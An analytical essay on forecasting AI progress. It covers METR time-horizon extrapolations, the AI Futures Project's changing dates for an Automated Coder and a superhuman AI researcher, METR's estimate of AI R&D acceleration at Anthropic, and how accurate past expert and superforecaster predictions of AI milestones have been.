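The measure it chose is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

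When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a *b* of 1 succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 10 hours. The AI may finish a 40-hour task in far less than 40 hours, because the time a human needs is used only to measure the task's difficulty.

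*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. It found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

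The measurement is weakest for long tasks. By January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In the title of METR's November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Errors in the human times have a limited effect on the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The exception would be an error that grows with task length, for example if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder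 tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for that.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans also needn't make it equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. The early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This gives little reason to expect a slowdown now, since difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range.

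### Working out a date

The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

Suppose the 50% horizon was one working week in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was new. Suppose also that a forecaster thinks AI could take over a company's coding once the horizon reaches a working year of 50 weeks. Going from one week to 50 takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 20 months, so the forecast is May 2028. The table shows other thresholds and doubling times.

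| Threshold | 3.6 months | 5 months | 7 months | 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | April 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year | May 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 | January 2028 |
| Three years | November 2028 | September 2029 | December 2030 | April 2028 |
| Thirty years | November 2029 | February 2031 | November 2032 | September 2028 |

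While growth is fast, the threshold has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it tenfold, from three years to thirty, delays the date by one year at the fastest constant rate and almost two at the slowest. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add two doublings, or about seven months, if *b* is 1.

The last column shows superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the one before. The AI Futures Project argues for it on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. In this example that happens in September 2029, so every threshold, however high, is reached by then. The assumption strongly affects the forecast, and the data so far aren't enough to determine how quickly the doubling times should shrink, if they shrink at all.

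### From AI 2027 to the model of December 2025

AI 2027 used a time-horizon method alongside its benchmarks-and-gaps model. The method started from METR's trend and allowed for a doubling time of about four months, superexponential growth, and AI that speeds up research before it can do all the coding. With median inputs, the earlier modelling predicted that the Superhuman Coder would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

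The December 2025 model kept the time horizon but replaced calendar time with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster chooses the horizon that corresponds to the Automated Coder, and the model converts it into the effective compute needed. The forecast date moves later if a shortage of chips or money slows the growth of effective compute, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

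A second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. A third stage covers how such a system changes the pace of progress.

With median inputs, the new model put full automation of coding in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed the delay of three to five years mostly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI. The project had become less optimistic about speed-ups before coding is fully automated, which looked like a mistake eleven months later.

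Lifland also adjusted the model's output by hand. His own inputs gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

### April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues still used the time horizon as their measure, now with METR's newer set of tasks and results from newer models. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon grows exponentially with a constant four-month doubling time, it reaches the lower threshold a little over six months sooner.

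By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers).

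Revenue is easy to count, but choosing a threshold is hard because no particular revenue means that an AI can do all of a company's coding. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Halving the $100 trillion threshold brings the date forward by only six months, but revenue trends change often.

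Coding uplift was the group's favourite. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra part, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

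| Kokotajlo's inputs, with one change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold matters less than the present uplift, and the evidence on that uplift conflicts. In experiments reported in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift in a survey that April. Todd doubted that figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated their own speed-up. He cited an estimate of about 1.6-fold by Ryan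 Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Output figures suggest a higher number. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must be making researchers more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

Running the same experiment on each new model would be a better way to estimate the doubling time. METR piloted one in November. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task and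 compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

All three measures gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, which seems about right. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the same few people hadn't chosen the thresholds for all three.

| Update | Measure | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
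| April 2026 | Time horizon, with newer tasks and models | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

(These are dates for the Automated Coder. Halstead's median in August was January 2029.)

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The next revision came less than three months later, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews.

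METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

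METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also reported that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. The public case therefore depends largely on AECI.

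dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI graph and found another good fit. In this version, scores jump once with Anthropic's Mythos models and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no change of pace, but that doesn't exclude a jump with a smaller change. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

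Anthropic's own numbers partly support METR. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

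*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that today's figure is about ten.

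Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is consistent with a tenfold estimate, but self-reports have been far too high before. The other evidence is harder to reconcile with that estimate. If Opus 4.6 doubled a researcher's speed and Fable 5 increased it by a further factor of 1.8, the combined speed-up is only 3.6-fold. Anthropic's internal models may be well ahead of Fable 5, and one script is a poor sample of research. Still, the gap is some reason to suspect that the true acceleration is below METR's central estimate, or that AI is causing less of it than METR guessed.

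### The November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple way to get close to that number is to add 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1, which gives 1.72. If dprkay's slope of 1.63 is right and the 80% still holds, the figure falls to 1.5.

Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The acceleration was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had seemed too optimistic about speed-ups only a year before.

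In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now all the authors expect one in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A SAR can also do all the coding in AI research, so Lifland's date for the Automated Coder must now be at least two years earlier than it was in August.

They reached the new date by several routes:

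| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

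The last method needs the most caution. The August model runs many simulations with different inputs, and Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and one of its unlikely settings is true. But fewer than 4% of the runs matched, so the model itself may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs are no guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 by then.

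The other methods are simpler, and most of them agree on the second half of 2027. But they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, including its staff's estimates of their own speed-up. If that data misrepresents Anthropic's progress, several of the forecasts would be affected at once.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This is a substantial assumption, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and the authors want a pause. If companies or governments slowed development, a later date wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

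### Whether the threshold hides the obstacles

The argument for using a trend is that it accounts for obstacles nobody has thought of. AI has overcome many obstacles since 2019, and each appears in METR's data as an ordinary part of the growth. A forecaster who extends the trend doesn't have to know what the next obstacle is, what it depends on, or whether engineers will find a way around it. Lists of obstacles have also held up poorly. Kokotajlo complains that critics have spent ten years naming limitations of deep learning that it then overcame.

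But a trend can only include obstacles that appear in its tasks. The forum post *interpreting the metr time horizons post* pointed out that METR's original tasks came mostly from software and related fields, where models do best, and excluded kinds of problem that models struggled with. A commenter replied that models completing month-long software projects would still be strong evidence that AGI was plausible within a few years. The commenter is right, but that evidence wouldn't establish where on the trend to put the threshold for AGI.

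If the tasks leave out an obstacle, the threshold has to be raised to allow for it, and Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps gives an idea of how much. The first gap ended with month-long projects. Lifland's medians for the other six added up to 24.5 months, or about eight doublings at the three months per doubling he used then. To allow for those six gaps with the time horizon alone, he would have had to raise the threshold from one month to about 24 years.

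Kokotajlo first set the threshold for a similar milestone at three years, then cut it to one. He may well be right that the other gaps will mostly close along the way. But readers couldn't see which obstacles he had stopped worrying about. If he had listed a time for each obstacle, he would have had to change the estimates for particular ones.

The AI Futures Project's model also keeps a separate obstacle, treating research taste as a stage after coding. That seems wise, because models did poorly on the tasks requiring judgement that METR included in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on tasks that a computer can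 check, but training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

How much a gap like this matters depends on whether it is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% time horizons on real research work, and found them 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. If that ratio stays the same, a high enough threshold can allow for it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would lag the benchmark by a year and a half. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, in which case no fixed threshold would be high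 enough.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller ratio, estimating that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite and that the gap is not growing rapidly. For tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it estimates a 50% horizon about 20 times longer than METR's. Some of the difference from Naam's figures may come from the required success rate, since unreliability on messy work shortens an AI's horizon more at 80% than at 50%.

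A single model's time horizon can vary by a factor of forty or more between easily checked tasks and typical company work. A forecaster who extrapolates one of these horizons has to say which kind of work the milestone requires, which means naming at least some of the obstacles. Much of the Automated Coder's work can be checked by running the code, so METR's trend is probably a good guide for that milestone. The date for a superhuman AI researcher depends much more on how fast research taste improves, and researchers have far less data on that.

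## How accurate milestone forecasts have been

Many of the dates that people forecast for AI milestones have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked. A forecaster can be wrong about when a milestone will be reached or, even with the date right, about how close it brings us to human-level AI. Most of the evidence is about the accuracy of the dates.

### How to score a date

A dated forecast can be scored by splitting it into yes-or-no questions with deadlines. Suppose that at the end of 2022 a forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of managing some task by the end of 2024, 50% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2032, and that AI managed it in mid-2025. The Brier score for each answer is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 if AI managed the task by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. She gets (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for the 2024 deadline,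 (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 for 2026 and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for 2032.

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then, so one event can't test a median date. Testing medians takes a large set of forecasts, in which about half of the events should happen before their median dates.

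Forecasts are harder to judge when some of the events haven't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 tasks a 20% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026 and a median date of 2032. If her probabilities are exactly right, AI will have managed about four of the tasks by the end of 2026, all of them years before the median. Someone who looks only at those four will conclude that her dates were far too late. A fair test compares the number of tasks she expected by then, which is the sum of her probabilities, with the number AI achieved.

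Forecasts of a maximum, such as the best benchmark score by the end of the year, have the same problem. A new model's score can show in March that such a forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Grading forecasts before they are due therefore makes underestimates look more common than they are.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2022

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared researchers' forecasts for the tasks in the first ESPAI with what AI had achieved. The forecasts implied that AI would manage nine of the tasks by early 2023, and Levermore judged that it had managed ten. The Brier score was 0.19 in this version of the post and 0.21 in another. Making every date later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29, so the researchers had no strong bias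 towards dates that were too early or too late.

The forecasters did less well at predicting *which* tasks AI would manage. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks in the survey, a forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored about 0.22, hardly worse than they did.

The count also depends on some borderline cases, such as the task of writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post gave one of GPT-3.5's attempts "a 5 - maybe a 6", and Levermore agreed that this wasn't quite a high mark. He thought GPT-4, which came out two weeks after the post, probably met the standard.

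Forecasters did much worse on language models' exam scores. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems. The best MATH score was then about 7%, and a year later it was 50.3%. One forecaster commented on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, that Hypermind's website had limited how wide a range people could enter. But he thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. The MATH results available when he made his forecast came from models that didn't write out their working. Having models do so was a simple change that later helped a great deal.

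Steinhardt initially thought that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters had. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he found the reverse, with experts doing pretty well.

The experts in that second comparison were among the 169 experts and superforecasters who took part in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

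| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look much better here, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more progress in their own field, which would explain why they were more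 accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the program.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The review came after the deadline, so it did not grade the forecasts too early.

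| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
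| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%, so people who answered late had less progress left to predict. Some forecasters can't have read the background notes, because they forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum.

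The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure.

### LEAP's panel and its forecasts

LEAP's expert panel is slightly smaller, but more senior and less self-selected. The organisers invited the most-cited researchers, staff at leading companies and others whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

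Each month the panelists get five or six questions with written resolution criteria and past data. The median expert spends 44 minutes on them, about three times as long as ESPAI's respondents. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes use scoring rules that reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting what she believes. For example, if the result is above her 75th-percentile forecast, she loses three times as much as if it were the same distance below.

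People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results barely changed.

The LEAP survey was carefully designed, but one of its figures is easy to misread. Its organisers reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the question asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose it could still be almost certain that progress won't be rapid.

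The benchmark questions are clearer, and the panel has done badly on them.

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
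| The same, end of 2030 | 33% | As above |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The median expert's forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score missed modestly, and the result was inside the range that the median expert thought likely. The median expert had given only a 25% chance that the best score would be above 93% by the end of 2030, but the later score passed that level more than four years early. The public had expected a best score of just 50% by the end of 2030. AI Digest's forecasters came closer to the 2025 score than LEAP's panel, even though they answered about half a year earlier. LEAP had shown its panelists a current best score of 19%, based on Epoch AI's own tests, and this may have kept their forecasts low.

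Measuring what existing models could do was also little help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted every problem that any model had solved even once, which came to 57% of the benchmark. The 70% limit was probably fair for the models of 2025, but within about a year the best score was far above it.

The error in the coding forecast is less dramatic than it looks, because the benchmark's hard set had only 15 problems, according to a note below Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%), while the experts' forecast for 2026 was about two (14%). The best earlier models had each solved one. Still, the experts had not expected AI to solve five until 2030.

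The panel's caution seems to have come from extending the time-horizon trend for a few months and then assuming that it would nearly stop. When the April 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original trend. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would then take about three years. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the median member of the public said 2037.

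### Who has been most accurate

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, ranked several groups on how well they had predicted the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

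Todd's forecasts were higher than most but often still too low. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, however, may turn out too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

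Todd graded some of these forecasts two months before they were due, so he was more likely to find underestimates. The early grading can't explain much of the result, because the FrontierMath score had already passed the panel's forecast for 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old and new trends. He also treated benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and thinks his later forecasts were more accurate.

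### The proof expected in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, over 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The median in the 2023 round was 2050, so the forecast moved later during a year of rapid improvement in AI. Todd reports that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. In November, according to Williams, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was produced with Claude.

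How likely the researchers thought success within two years was depends on the shape of their forecast distribution as well as its 30-year median. A gamma distribution with that median and a shape parameter of 2 gives a 0.6% chance. With a shape parameter of 1, which puts much more probability in the early years, the chance is 4.5%.

Other forecasters gave similar odds. Todd put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. LEAP's median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030, although that question also counted AI substantially assisting in solving a Millennium Prize problem. A quarter of the experts gave at least 20% for 2027.

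This result alone wouldn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But forecasters had also given low probabilities to the Olympiad gold medal, the 2022 score on MATH and the 2026 score on FrontierMath. Anyone who underestimated models' mathematical ability would have made all of these errors, so together they are strong evidence of one large mistake rather than several independent ones.

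The panelists' written reasons show what the mistake was. A mathematician wrote that AI could apply known techniques but that its pattern matching didn't extend to deep creativity. A sceptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Optimists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one and would do so within a year to a year and a half. OpenAI, not DeepMind, produced the first solution 20 months after his statement, two months later than he had predicted.

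Some sceptics thought no solution could count by 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. If LEAP's organisers wait for the Institute's decision, the 2027 question could still resolve as "no", and these sceptics would get a good score for a forecast that missed the actual solution.

AI progress in 2026 surprised even people who follow it closely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits ten forecasts from that January. The blogger's forecast for software time horizons already looked too low by early March. Another forecast, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, had apparently failed by the summer, although the details turned out to be more ambiguous.

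### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is an exception, because AI has mostly progressed more slowly than it described. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. That left AI about three months behind by the end of 2025, counting from the scenario's publication in April.

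It did especially badly on coding uplift. In the comments, the AI Futures Project explained that its starting figure had been too high, because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI slowed developers down. The group's revised estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. So part of the miss came from overestimating uplift at the start, and uplift may have grown faster than the grade suggests.

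In August, Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which would leave it two to five months behind. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It describes the course of events its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace is roughly what they should have expected. The praise seems deserved for 2025 and 2026, although the writers graded their own predictions. It is too early to check the predictions for 2027, which made the scenario famous.

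### Forecasts that were too early

Other forecasts have been far too early, mainly when they were about machines taking over whole jobs.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Murphy and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. One of their panelists said that self-driving had always seemed much closer than it was.

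The panel may be repeating the error. Its median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 7% of trips in 2027, which would require growth of about 3.5-fold a year from the 2024 level. Superforecasters expect 2%, which would require slightly more than doubling each year. One panelist extrapolated the planned growth of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, and got 1.4% for January 2028, before accounting for Tesla. On this question, the superforecasters' lower forecast looks more realistic.

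Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans patients need and carry out procedures, so a machine that read every image perfectly would still not do the whole job.

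Company leaders have made the boldest claims about coding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be doing 90% of coding "within six months". One of LEAP's panelists, who took this to mean all coding in the United States, called the forecast "a fantastic dud". Like many such claims, it is hard to score because AI's share of coding could be very different inside an AI company than across the whole country. Under Todd's rule, six months might mean as much as 18, which would move Amodei's date from September 2025 to September 2026.

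The rule is less useful for longer forecasts. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. The end of 2027 was then three years away. Multiplying that by the same factor gives nine years, so the forecast would allow any date up to the start of 2034.

### What reaching the milestones meant

Forecasters have done even worse at predicting what else a machine would be able to do once it reached a milestone. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but almost thirty years later machines still can't do every task that people do. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 but couldn't do a lawyer's job.

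AI produced the proofs of 2026 without many of the abilities that researchers had expected it to develop first. ESPAI's 2023 respondents expected such a proof three years after HLMI, so someone who relied on that order would have concluded from the Navier–Stokes proof that machines could already do nearly everything else. It's too early to say how soon human-level AI will follow the proofs.

One explanation, that the milestones were bad proxies, fits the bar exam but not the proofs. The bar exam leaves out most of a lawyer's job. Research mathematicians, however, are paid to prove new theorems, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The mathematical ability is real, but AI did not gain the other abilities that were expected to accompany it.

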